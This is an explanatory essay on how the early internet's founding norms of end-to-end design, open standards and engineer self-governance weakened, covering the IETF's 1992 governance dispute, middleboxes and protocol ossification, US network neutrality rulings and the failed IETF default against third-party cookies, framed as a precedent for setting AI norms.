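# How the early internet's founding norms weakened, and what that implies for setting AI norms early

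## The early internet's norms and how norms weaken

The internet began as a research project of the US Defense Department and opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. The engineers who built it before then shared norms, which are expectations about proper conduct that people follow even when nobody makes them. They kept the network simple and left control to the computers at its edges, wrote technical standards in the open, and governed it without putting states in charge. Each of these norms has since weakened in some places and survived or recovered in others.

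People who want norms for artificial intelligence (AI) look to the early internet as a precedent, in which a technical community settled how things should work before governments and large companies took much interest. Vermeer (2024) wrote in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the internet's early development "might represent a best-case scenario" for a public-private partnership led by the private side.

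### From ARPANET to TCP/IP

Late in 1969 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research funder inside the Defense Department, began running a network called ARPANET. It connected computers at the Stanford Research Institute, the University of Utah and two University of California campuses, so that researchers at one site could use the machines at another. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts how an informal group of graduate students, rather than ARPA's officials or the contractors who built the hardware, wrote the rules those computers used to exchange data.

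A network of this kind cuts each message into packets, small blocks of data that carry an address and travel separately. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for formatting and exchanging data. Engineers stack protocols in layers, each doing one job on top of the layer below, so they can replace one layer without rebuilding the rest. The endpoints are the computers that send and receive the message. Routers between them read the address on each packet and forward it.

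The students designed their protocol for a single, uniform network. By the early 1970s ARPA was also building radio and satellite networks, which had different packet sizes, delays and ways of failing, and the old protocol could not connect them. The solution took its lasting form in 1981 as two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses packets and moves them from network to network without guaranteeing that they arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the endpoints, where it puts packets back in order and resends any that went missing. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET's operators switched off the old protocol for good, leaving only TCP/IP.

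The group that did this was tiny. David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's early architects, recalled that they were "just twelve dudes in a room", with Defense Department money and someone from the National Security Agency present (Woods, 2026, *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*). He said of outside attention, "In the 1970s, who cared?" In 1982 Clark estimated that the internet had no more than 25 networks and a few hundred hosts (computers attached to the network), according to *The problem of future users* (Malcic, 2016). Most users were academics who knew or could find out who the others were, and the designers gave security a low priority. TCP/IP could not check whether a packet came from the address it carried.

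### Three norms

Under the end-to-end principle, functions that need information only the application has belong in the communicating computers, not in the network between them. In TCP, for example, the endpoints check whether a whole file has arrived, because only they can tell. A router doesn't need to distinguish part of a file from part of a conversation to forward it. Someone with an idea for a new service can therefore write the software for two endpoints and start, without asking the people who run the network.

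Openness, the second norm, means that anyone may read, implement and help write the standards, and that anyone may build on the network without permission. It works mainly through the RFC series. The students who began the series chose the name Request for Comments to signal that "anyone could say anything and that nothing was official" (quoted in Bucknall et al.). The notes later became the authoritative record of internet standards, though the series also includes essays and rules of procedure. Bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, an intergovernmental organisation, used more formal and less open procedures.

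Internet governance without states in charge began as administrative work. In 1973 Elizabeth Feinler, who ran ARPANET's information centre, kept a handwritten directory of the sites online, with a contact and phone number for each. Malcic treats such work, and the naming system that grew out of it, as the earliest form of internet governance, long before ICANN, the non-profit corporation that has coordinated names and addresses since 1998. The later term "multistakeholder governance" means that engineers, companies, civil society and governments share decisions, with no final say reserved to states. In the 1970s there were few stakeholders besides the engineers, who governed themselves.

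US agencies paid for the research and were early customers for it, but they left design decisions largely to the engineers. The IETF's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force* (1992) record that the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department's research agency, the Department of Energy and NASA were still jointly sponsoring the engineers' main standards meeting in July 1992. The norm of self-government therefore concerned who made decisions and did not require independence from state money. It had developed under one unusually hands-off state.

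### How the IETF decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet protocols, grew out of the ARPANET community and became a separate body in January 1986. It has no formal membership and reserves no seats for governments. Anyone may join a working group's public mailing list and argue, and by custom people speak for themselves rather than for their employers.

Anyone may submit a proposal as a draft. The working group criticises and revises it until the chair judges that there is rough consensus, meaning that the group has heard every objection, though it need not have satisfied every objector. The draft then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of experienced participants who manage the process. Another committee of senior engineers, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), oversees the general direction. In the 1990s a specification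 could advance beyond its first stage as a standard only if at least two teams had independently built versions that worked together.

Clark put the creed on a slide in July 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." In the same slides, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992), he listed "growing our processes to match our size" among the things he thought the group was bad at. In *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, the historian Andrew Russell reads the phrase as a statement of political as well as technical values.

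### The rival standards and the revolt of 1992

The war in Russell's title was with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a suite of protocols that the International Organization for Standardization and the telephone administrations' standards committee developed together. OSI had the better backing for most of the 1980s. The European Community, national telephone monopolies and large manufacturers all endorsed it. Digital Equipment Corporation, one of those manufacturers, moved its popular network design, DECnet, to OSI in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum.

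National delegations negotiated all of OSI's specifications before anyone had working versions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the need to reconcile so many interests made the results enormously complex, and products from different makers worked together poorly. Universities were already running TCP/IP, and by the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over it. The rapid growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 settled the contest in TCP/IP's favor. OSI disappeared as a working suite, though parts survive, including the format of the digital certificates that secure websites.

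The engineers had been less sure of the outcome. The RFC Editor's December 1991 report, *Towards the Future Internet Architecture*, records one view that the community should let TCP/IP "strangle in its success" and switch to OSI, and the opposing view that OSI would have many of the same problems.

Russell disputes that the result was a victory of openness over closed committees. He argues that OSI's old-fashioned procedures were in an important sense more open, because the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department. His argument appears in a summary of his later book, which Dave Crocker quotes from a mailing list in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026). It has some merit. The IETF was open to anyone with the skill, the time and a network connection, but in 1985 that was a small and mostly American group. OSI gave seats to many interests that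 had none of those things, which made it slower.

The internet and OSI camps came into conflict in 1992. During 1991, engineers had grown worried that the internet would run out of addresses and that routers' tables were becoming too large. A working group known as ROAD proposed a short-term remedy but reached no conclusion about the long term, and the IESG recommended further study. In June 1992, after a conference in Kobe, Japan, the IAB considered the IESG's plan and favoured drawing on CLNP, OSI's counterpart to IP. Many engineers took this as a decision to put the rival's protocol at the centre of the internet.

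Steve Deering, an engineer at Xerox, sent his protest to the lists on 2 July. In *Re: IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, Deering (1992) complained that the change would replace addresses that were too short with addresses that were too long, at great cost and for little gain. He was also "dismayed at the undemocratic and closed nature of the decision making process" and wanted an open evaluation of the alternatives. He had joined the ROAD group himself after finding out about it by accident and asking what was going on.

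The dispute peaked two weeks later at the IETF's meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Clark showed his slides. Vint Cerf, a co-designer of TCP/IP and president of the Internet Society, which sponsored the IAB, performed a striptease on the theme "IP on Everything". Bradner (2026), in *Internet Talk Radio*, remembers it as an answer to the reaction against Kobe. The choice of protocol went back to open discussion. In August Cerf asked for a working group on how the community made its decisions, and Steve Crocker, who chaired it, later wrote the fullest account.

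*The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* (Crocker, 1994) describes about 20 megabytes of email argument, a large amount for the time, and a proposal to abolish both the IAB and the IESG. At the November meeting, IAB members proposed a milder change, in which the IESG would take over all decisions on standards, including the final one. That moved authority a step closer to the working groups and made the radical plan unnecessary.

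Choosing the leaders was harder because the community wanted a say, but the IETF had no formal members and so no list of voters for an election. Instead, a committee of seven volunteers would nominate people for two-year terms, subject to ratification by another body. Volunteers needed only to have attended two IETF meetings, and if more than seven came forward, the committee would be drawn by lot. By the following spring, new members had joined both boards, "chosen for the first time by a selection committee" (IETF, 1993).

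### Commercial traffic

Through the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research in the United States, managed NSFNET, the long-distance backbone that joined regional networks. Its acceptable use policy reserved the backbone for research and education, but Vermeer writes that the NSF also told the regional networks to look for commercial customers, because a larger customer base would reduce costs for everyone. A company could therefore buy a local connection but could not send ordinary business traffic across the country on the public backbone. This left room for private long-distance networks, which the NSF intended its policies to encourage. In 1995 the NSF stopped funding NSFNET, private companies took over the infrastructure, and the remaining restrictions on commercial traffic ended.

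By then the internet had grown beyond the people who built it. Guidelines from 1982 set a planning limit of about 1,000 networks, which Clark estimated at 25,000 hosts. The actual count reached roughly 70,000 about two decades after ARPANET began. In November 1988 a self-copying program released by a graduate student, Robert Morris, disabled more than 6,000 machines and showed that trust among colleagues no longer protected the network. Then the Web, introduced in August 1991, drew in people who had never heard of the IETF.

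### How norms spread

It is harder to determine which norms those newcomers adopted than how many newcomers there were. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and divide its life cycle into three stages.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that some conduct is right or wrong. If they win over a critical mass, the second stage begins, a cascade in which others quickly adopt the norm because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy or want to think well of themselves. In the third, internalisation, people follow the norm without discussing it. Women's suffrage is the standard example. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight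 more did so in the next twenty years, often without domestic pressure. Many norms never reach the tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink place very roughly at a third of all countries.

Finnemore and Sikkink's theory is about states, and it fits the internet's engineers only in part. Emergence is easy to recognise in the RFC series and in slogans like Clark's. Internalisation is too, since they single out professions as groups that train their members to value some things above others. The cascade fits less well. A country that gave women the vote had, at least officially, accepted the norm. But a telephone company that installed TCP/IP in 1994 most likely did so because everyone it wanted to reach was already using it, and it could do so without sharing the designers' view of what a network ought to be. The technology therefore probably spread well beyond the people who had internalised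 the norms.

### What counts as erosion

A breach alone is poor evidence that a norm is failing. Norms can't be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for disapproval from others and excuses from the offender. When the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, the explanation was a sign that it recognised a norm against them. A breach can even strengthen a norm. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch, 2023) traces the ban on torture through findings against Greece, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. Disputes over the Israeli and US cases led the responsible UN committee to restate in 2008 that the ban is absolute.

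*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) offers a workable test of whether a norm is eroding. A norm is stable while compliance is fairly high and people still describe breaches as breaches. It is eroding when breaches become widespread and people stop describing them that way. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of dispute. Disputes over how a norm applies to a case are normal and tend to make the norm more precise, while disputes over whether it should bind anyone at all tend to weaken it. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), a later book on several such disputes, reached much the same result, but found that disputes over application also do harm if they never end.

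By this test, the norm of openness was still strong in 1992. Critics loudly called the IAB's action a breach, and those accused did not defend closed decision-making. Crocker reports that many if not all of them said they had only meant to offer advice. The dispute was about whether the norm had been broken, and it led to written rules that made the next breach easier to spot.

A change in the norm itself is different from weakening. People may keep professing a norm while its meaning shifts. Equality between the sexes, for example, means more today than it did forty years ago. An authority may also withdraw a rule, as the NSF did when it openly ended the limits on commercial traffic that it had set as a funder. That decision was not erosion, whatever effect the companies that followed had on the engineers' norms.

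This way of measuring is disputed. *Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) argues that claims of norm death are usually wrong, that norms form part of larger structures, and that compliance is overrated as a measure. In the case of openness, standards may stay free for anyone to read while the services built on them close. Scholars also disagree about what to measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists legal and institutional footing, compliance and concordance among the candidates, and finds that choosing different measures often leads to competing conclusions. For example, the IETF's procedures could remain intact on paper while practice on the network moved far from them.

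The other difficulty is that people say nothing about a norm both when everyone has internalised and follows it and when nobody expects it to be followed any more. To tell these cases apart, one has to find a breach and see how people talk about it.

By 1992 organisations worried about attacks were placing firewalls and mail relays between their own computers and the rest of the internet. In the slides for his talk, Clark objected that relays broke the protocols' assumption of universal connectivity, and he wrote "Yuck!" beside the words "mail relays". But he advised improving security at the endpoints and designing a proper architecture for relays: "Make it work. Accept it." Near the end of the talk he gave a general rule: "Things get worse slowly. People adjust."

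## How control moved from the endpoints into the network

The firewalls and mail relays that Clark told his colleagues to accept in 1992 fit poorly with a rule he had helped to write down. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, by Saltzer, Reed and Clark, gave the end-to-end principle its standard statement in 1984, after designers had followed it for years without naming it. The principle as they stated it dealt only with where designers should place a function, and it allowed the network to provide an incomplete version of that function to improve performance.

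### Careful file transfer

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that must move a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk without damage. A's half of the program reads the file in blocks and passes them to A's communication software, which splits the data into packets. The network carries the packets to B. B's communication software extracts the data and hands it to B's half of the program, which writes it to disk.

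Almost any of these steps can go wrong. A's disk may return bad data because of a hardware fault. Software on either computer may copy the data incorrectly, or the processor or memory may fail briefly. The network may lose a packet, change its bits or deliver it twice. Either computer may crash halfway through.

Saltzer and colleagues preferred one check at the end to guarding every step separately with duplicate copies and retries. Guarding every step would require all the software involved to be correct, including software that other people wrote, and doing everything three times is wasteful when failures are rare. In their approach, A keeps a checksum with the file, a number computed from the contents that almost certainly changes if they do. After writing the file, B reads it back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer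 is complete; otherwise the program starts again. The check catches a fault at any step because it compares the original file with the copy on B's disk.

Even if the network never lost or altered a packet, disks could still fail, software miscopy data and computers crash, so the program would still need its final check. With that check, the file will be correct whether or not the network is reliable, though a more reliable network means fewer retries.

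Programmers at MIT learned by accident that error checks between gateways, the computers that pass packets from one network to the next, don't guarantee that data arrives intact. Gateways connected several local networks there, and a checksum protected each packet on every hop between them. The programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and their owners ended up comparing damaged files by hand with old listings.

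The risk of corruption grows with a file's length. If each byte has an independent chance *p* of triggering an error, a file of *n* bytes arrives intact with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). At the MIT gateway's rate of one error in a million bytes, a file of 50,000 bytes had about a 95% chance of getting through once intact and a 37% chance of getting through twenty times intact. A file of 10 million bytes would have had about one chance in 22,000 of getting through once intact.

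The same formula shows why a network should still provide some reliability. Saltzer and colleagues imagine one that loses one message in a hundred. A file of 100 messages then arrives whole 37% of the time, so a program that resends the entire file after each failure needs nearly three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 messages needs about 23,000 attempts. Resending only the missing messages would reduce the total for the longer file to about 1,010 message transmissions.

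The end-to-end argument doesn't settle where that resending should happen. TCP does it at the endpoints. A network could do it faster by repairing each loss close to where it occurred, but then every application bears the overhead of the repair, including those it harms. In a phone call, holding back later packets until a damaged one has arrived again causes delays that disturb the conversation more than a brief gap would, and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something. With a recorded voice message, the listener can't ask, and a short delay in storing it does no harm. Saltzer and colleagues concluded that the argument was "not an absolute rule" and that a designer had to take care in deciding what the endpoints were.

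### From a design rule to a political norm

The 1984 paper was about correctness and efficiency, but it also remarked that designers should resist the temptation to "help" by adding functions, because they often specify a network before anyone knows what its applications will be.

Twelve years later, the principle was used to describe the whole internet. Carpenter (1996), in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, a statement for the Internet Architecture Board, wrote that the community believed "the intelligence is end to end rather than hidden in the network". He also asked that the network hold no information that a conversation depends on, so that a conversation can fail for good only if one of its endpoints fails, which engineers call fate-sharing. A packet's addresses had to stay the same from departure to arrival. Some of the language was already political, such as the satisfaction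 that "nobody owns the Internet". But Carpenter warned that principles that "seem sacred today will be deprecated tomorrow", and he did not want any of this treated as dogma.

The board returned to the subject in *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, in which Kempf and Austein (2004) traced how the end-to-end principle had widened. They wrote that openness, user choice and the ease of starting new services, though absent from the original statement, had come to matter at least as much as the principle itself. They argued for protecting innovation on practical grounds, since putting software on a web page is far easier than persuading a series of network operators to modify their networks.

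The narrow rule and the wide norm can lead to different judgments of the same practice. An access provider, the company that sells a home or office its connection, may store popular videos near its customers so that they play smoothly. This is consistent with the 1984 argument because it is a performance aid. But Kempf and Austein observed that providers typically made such services available only inside their own networks, where they added nothing to the open internet. That is a loss under the wider norm. Both sides of the later dispute over network neutrality appealed to "end-to-end" but often meant different things by it.

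### Five pressures on the principle

Clark and Blumenthal (2000) named five pressures that were moving functions from the endpoints into the network. Their paper, *Rethinking the Design of the Internet*, is the best-known explanation of the shift.

As the internet came to connect strangers, organisations could no longer trust the computer at the other end, which might belong to an attacker, so they put defences in between. Kempf and Austein thought this loss of trust was perhaps the most important change of the previous fifteen years. But they pointed out that the end-to-end principle had never required users to trust each other, and that endpoints could do much of the checking themselves.

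Applications had also become more demanding. Video calls, unlike email, need data to arrive without repeated delays, but the internet delivered data on a best-effort basis, with no guarantee of timing. Companies responded by placing servers around the network, close to their users.

Access providers wanted to differentiate their services because plain connections had become a commodity with thin margins, and extra services inside their own networks offered a way to earn more. Third parties such as employers and governments wanted to intervene in other people's communications, sometimes to keep order and sometimes to tax or censor. New users were also less expert than earlier ones, and many were glad to let someone else handle installation, configuration and security.

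Some of these pressures matched what users wanted. People wanted smooth video and protection from attackers, and most did not want to maintain their own computers. Only the providers' search for revenue and the third parties' interventions can readily be described as someone taking control away from the endpoints, and some of those interventions were benign. Kempf and Austein therefore advised against treating the principle as one "that allows no compromise". They argued that if the existing engineers ignored the pressures, customers would turn to others who might not understand the consequences of their designs.

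In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal later tried to restate the principle to fit these conditions. They noted that Saltzer's paper had divided everything into the communication system and the rest. A mail server belongs to "the rest", so the argument permits it, but it doesn't look much like an endpoint. They proposed considering trust as well as position. On that view, a mail server that a user has chosen and relies on differs from a device that an operator has inserted without telling anyone, even if both sit between sender and recipient.

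### What the devices in the middle break

A middlebox is a device between two communicating computers that inspects, changes or blocks traffic instead of only forwarding it. The most common kind performs network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. NAT came into use because IPv4, the version of IP in general use, has about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the devices that now need one. When a laptop at home sends a packet, the home router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, picks a port number to distinguish this conversation from others at that address, and records the port and private address in a table. When the reply arrives, the router looks up the port and restores the private address.

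This breaks Carpenter's rule about addresses and causes practical problems. The router can't deliver a packet from outside that has no matching entry in its table, so two people behind such routers usually need a third computer's help to connect directly. An application that writes its own address inside its messages will send the wrong one. If the router loses its table, conversations can fail even though both endpoints are working, which is what fate-sharing was meant to prevent.

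IPv6, a newer version with vastly more addresses, would remove the original reason for translation. About thirty years after work on it began, only 40% of users have access to it, according to *Ossification and the Internet* (2025) from APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Networks that support both versions can't drop the older one, IPv4, until most other networks have moved. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) suggests that continued growth within IPv4 alone could split it into disconnected zones around the servers of large content distributors. Its author, who admits to being cynical, expects a highly fragmented network but also sees commercial pressure towards IPv6.

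Firewalls apply rules about which traffic may pass. A strict firewall allows only services its administrator already knows, so two endpoints can't simply start using a new application. Developers have often responded by disguising their traffic as web browsing, which makes the firewall less useful and encourages administrators to inspect traffic more closely. Inspection devices examine the contents of traffic as well as the addresses, to find attacks, identify applications or enforce a policy. Users lose confidentiality, and the operator can treat one application worse than another.

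Some middleboxes, called proxies, impersonate the far endpoint. They accept data from the sender, acknowledge it and open their own connection to the recipient. The sender may therefore receive an acknowledgment for data that never reaches the recipient. The early ARPANET had a milder form of this problem. It confirmed each delivery to the sender, but Saltzer and colleagues observed that the confirmation was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the recipient had acted on the message.

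All these devices make assumptions about how protocols behave. *Secure Middlebox-Assisted QUIC* (2023) describes how a middlebox's assumptions can become conditions for traffic to pass, even when its builders only wanted to improve performance. The standard may leave a packet field free for new uses, but if enough devices discard packets that use it, the field is fixed in practice. A new protocol can therefore fail even if no one opposes it. Engineers call this ossification, and it is the main reason designers of newer protocols encrypt so much of their control information.

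### How much interference there is

Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011), in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?*, measured the problem from inside 142 networks in 24 countries between September 2010 and April 2011. Volunteers ran a program that sent specially built packets to a server on a network without middleboxes. The server returned a copy of the headers it received, and the program compared them with what it had sent. The researchers tested the ports for ordinary and encrypted web traffic and port 34343, which belongs to no particular service.

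TCP headers have space for options, which two endpoints can use to agree on new features. When the researchers put an unfamiliar option in the opening packet, middleboxes removed it on 14% of paths using the ordinary web port and 4% using port 34343. Eight of 20 mobile phone networks removed the option from web traffic. Middleboxes also changed sequence numbers, which keep the data in order, on 18% of paths using the web port and 7% using port 34343. Some firewalls do this deliberately, because older computers chose numbers that attackers could guess.

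No path dropped an opening packet because of the new option. Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP if the endpoints negotiated each new feature at the start of a connection and could fall back to the old behaviour. The volunteers came largely from the IETF and research laboratories, and 41 of the networks were in Japan, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole internet.

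Later studies have covered many more paths. APNIC's *TCP path brokenness and transport layer evolution* (2020) reports that 38.9% of 52.8 million probed paths crossed at least one middlebox. Most of these devices did not harm the traffic. Potential impairments affected 6.5% of all paths, and outright blocking affected 0.1%. Ulukapi's *Investigating Middlebox Deployment and Characteristics in Dutch Autonomous Systems* surveyed 989 Dutch networks and found signs of interference on 4% of paths. Internet access and hosting companies ran most of the devices, and nearly half of those registered to Dutch networks appeared to be in other countries.

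More recently, Hilal, Albakour and colleagues published the *Path-impairing Middlebox ASN-IP Lookup Service* to accompany a 2026 conference paper. They found impairments in one-sixth as many blocks of IPv6 addresses as IPv4 addresses, but the number of impairing devices on IPv6 has tripled since 2022. Up to 87% of the impairments affected Multipath TCP, an extension that lets a phone use Wi-Fi and a mobile connection at once. Honda's group had taken its unfamiliar option from an early draft of the same extension. Hilal and colleagues also identify default configurations as a possible cause, which suggests that some operators break the end-to-end norm without having decided to.

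These studies tested different things on different paths, so together they don't show a trend. They may also miss some devices. Engineers map a path with traceroute, a tool that relies on each router lowering a counter in the packet by one. In *TTL Jumps*, Kappes, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found devices that reset this counter, often to a higher value, which hides the rest of the path. These devices affected at least 47 networks.

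The figures show that interference affects a minority of paths but is still a serious constraint. A company can't easily release a product that fails for one customer in twenty, so designers must plan for the worst paths. Removing the devices isn't realistic either. *PEMI* (2026), which proposes a middlebox to speed up the newer transport protocol QUIC, argues that networks need such devices for routing, security and load balancing. It suggests that they should recognise as little of a protocol's format as possible, and should neither alter packets nor block connections they don't recognise. That would keep much of the old norm while accepting that devices inside the network do some processing.

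### Network neutrality in the United States

Network neutrality is the rule that access providers should treat traffic alike, whatever its source, destination or application. It turned the end-to-end norm into a legal question after 2007. That year, customers of Comcast, the largest US cable company, noticed that their uploads kept breaking off when they used BitTorrent, which lets users' computers exchange files directly. Comcast's equipment detected this traffic and sent each computer forged packets that appeared to come from the other and carried an instruction to end the connection. Comcast first denied blocking anything, then defended the practice as reasonable management of a shared network. Both responses suggest that it knew of a norm against what it was doing.

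The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, ordered Comcast to stop in August 2008. In April 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC had not shown it had the authority to issue that order. The FCC issued general rules that December, and in January 2014 the same court struck down the rules' bans on blocking and discrimination.

The FCC's power over broadband depends on how US law classifies it. Companies that sell a "telecommunications service" are common carriers, which must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination. The FCC has much less power over an "information service", which is how it had classified broadband. In 2015 it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, throttling (deliberate slowing) and paid priority. A federal appeals court upheld this in 2016. A new majority at the FCC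 reversed the decision in 2017, and another restored it in April 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit set the restored rules aside. It held that broadband is an information service under the statute. It did not defer to the FCC's reading because the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that courts need not defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes.

In August 2025, groups that had defended the rules announced that they would not take the case to the Supreme Court. The ruling left state laws in place. California had passed its own neutrality law in 2018, and another appeals court refused to block it in 2022. Customers there therefore kept protections that the federal government could no longer provide under the existing statute.

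Access providers oppose strict limits on traffic management on engineering and economic grounds. *Designed for Change* (2009), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes the belief that the end-to-end principle forbids operators to manage traffic actively. The report is right about the 1984 paper, since Saltzer and colleagues expected networks to do some work to improve performance. A few heavy users on a shared cable can slow their neighbours' calls, and someone has to manage the congestion. Providers also argue that telephone-style regulation discourages investment in faster networks, and that competition and customers' complaints will restrain abuse.

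Supporters of neutrality reply that operators can manage congestion without singling out particular applications. The best evidence comes from Comcast, which by the end of 2008 had replaced its BitTorrent controls with a system that briefly lowered the priority of the heaviest users at busy times, whatever applications they were using. Supporters also point out that many providers sell television or telephone services that compete with what their customers can get online, and that many homes have little choice of provider. A new company that had to pay each provider for good treatment would once again need permission to innovate. The engineering case therefore justifies managing traffic but does little to justify choosing between applications. The rules' effect on investment is harder to judge because they changed often and many other things affect what providers spend.

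The norm has weakened unevenly. Comcast and other large providers have continued to promise publicly that they won't block or slow lawful traffic, even when no federal rule required it. But US mobile companies sell plans that limit video to a lower resolution, and they describe this in their terms as an ordinary feature. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, the expectation against blocking still has force, but providers often no longer need to excuse treating one kind of traffic worse than another.

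## How third-party tracking became the default on the web

Companies can track people across the web without a middlebox and without violating the end-to-end principle, because tracking takes place between a user's browser and the servers it contacts, all of which are endpoints. But the browser's maker decides much of what the user's endpoint does, mainly through default settings. In the late 1990s, IETF engineers wrote one such default into a standard, but the browser makers did not follow it.

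### A protocol with no memory

On the early web, a browser requested a page using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), the server sent a response, and the connection closed. The server treated each request as if it were the first from that browser. This made browsers and servers simple to write but online shops difficult to run, because a server couldn't tell that the person trying to pay had put a book in a basket two pages earlier. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* (Shah and Kesan, 2001) compares such a web to a vending machine, which has no record of its customers or their other purchases.

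Sites had only poor workarounds. They could write the contents of the basket into the page's address, but the basket then changed when the customer pressed the Back button. They could try to recognise the customer by IP address, but that address might change with every connection, and many people might share it.

Lou Montulli, a programmer at Netscape, invented the cookie in 1994. A server includes a short piece of text in its response, such as "id=7421", and the browser stores the text and sends it back whenever it contacts that server again. The text usually means nothing to anyone else, but the server can use it to look up a record in its own database. Montulli later told AFP that he had wanted websites to remember their visitors, not to track them, according to TechHQ's *Web cookies creator says they were invented for privacy, not tracking*. Shah and Kesan emphasise that Netscape was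 in a hurry to win the browser market, wanted to support online commerce, and did not make limiting the loss of privacy a goal.

### How an advertisement links two visits

A browser returns a cookie only to the server that set it, or to related servers in the same domain. This does not fully prevent one site from learning about visits to another, because a page can contain images from other servers, and the browser fetches those automatically. Suppose an advertising company runs a server called ads.example and rents space on two unrelated sites.

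1. The browser asks news.example for an article about back pain. The server returns the text, with an instruction to fetch a banner from ads.example.
2. The browser asks ads.example for the banner. It has no cookie for this server yet, but its request includes the address of the article. The server returns the banner with a cookie, "id=7421", that lasts a year, and records that browser 7421 opened an article about back pain.
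3. A week later the same person looks at running shoes on shoes.example. That page also contains an instruction to fetch a banner from ads.example.
4. The browser asks for the banner, and this time it sends "id=7421" along with the address of the shoe page. The server finds the existing record and adds the visit.

The news site and the shop have exchanged no information, and neither can read the advertising company's cookie. The rule about returning cookies has worked as designed, but the user never chose to visit ads.example. Engineers call a cookie from such a site a third-party cookie. The company's record contains no name at first, but if the user buys the shoes and the shop passes on their email address, the company can link the whole history to an identifiable person. Browsers now usually report only the site's name instead of the page's full address, but a site can still include the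 full address in its request for the banner.

Shah and Kesan give the example of DoubleClick, an advertising network that placed banners on both the ESPN and *New York Times* sites and could connect a reader's visits to the two.

### The standard that browser makers ignored

Discussion of a standard began on a public mailing list in April 1995. Brian Behlendorf, a web developer, proposed that the browser should choose the identifier and keep it only until the user closed the browser. This would have let a site follow visitors through its own pages while they kept control of the identifier. David Kristol of Bell Labs proposed a token that the browser would return only to the exact server that had issued it. Montulli proposed Netscape's cookie.

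In December 1995 the IETF's working group on HTTP asked the interested parties to agree on one design. Kristol led a subgroup to do this, and it grew to eight people, including Montulli. Several engineers preferred Kristol's simpler design, but Netscape's browser dominated the market and already supported cookies. The subgroup therefore adopted cookies and began tightening the rules for them.

In February 1996 the subgroup identified third-party cookies as a threat to privacy, though its members then knew almost nothing about advertising networks. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, had worked out for himself that a company could use such cookies to compile profiles, and he persuaded the others that Europeans in particular would object. The subgroup's draft required browsers to refuse cookies from any request that the user had no chance to review beforehand. Browsers could offer an option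 to accept them, but it had to be off by default.

The IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, wanted even stricter language but approved a compromise in December 1996. RFC 2109, by Kristol and Montulli, appeared in February 1997. Netscape added a control for refusing third-party cookies but left them on by default, as did Microsoft.

The standard also had a technical fault. When Netscape's Navigator received a cookie in the new format, it took the first item as the cookie's name and value, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer took the last item it didn't recognise. Fixing this reopened the argument about privacy, and by August 1997 people were repeating the same points. Kristol removed the disputed passages, got agreement on the rest, and put the passages back in February 1998. Nobody objected. The IESG then held the document for two years, mostly because it wanted a separate statement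 on the proper use of cookies. RFC 2965 came out in October 2000 with the same default, and the major browser makers largely ignored it. In 2011 the IETF replaced it with RFC 6265, which described cookies as browsers actually handled them and left the policy on third-party cookies to the browser makers.

### The advertisers' case

Advertising networks protested as soon as RFC 2109 appeared. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick told the working group that turning third-party cookies off by default amounted to banning them, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". He was probably right that few users would change it. In 2001 WebSideStory, a company that measured web traffic, found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in more than a billion page views. Kristol pointed out that this did not prove users had consented, since many had never heard of cookies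 or had given up on clumsy controls.

The industry's main argument was that advertising paid for the web. Yaron Goland of Microsoft warned that small sites depended on it and that the web would be less diverse without them. Montulli defends his invention on similar grounds in *In Defense Of The Cookie*, writing that the cookie and the "avalanche of advertising" that followed were necessary for the web to thrive. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) criticizes tracking in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, but accepts that advertising funds email, translation and news that people use without paying money, and that many people prefer targeted advertisements to random ones. But he argues that people who suspect they are being watched may avoid reading about an illness or a political subject, and that companies can use profiles to exclude or manipulate people.

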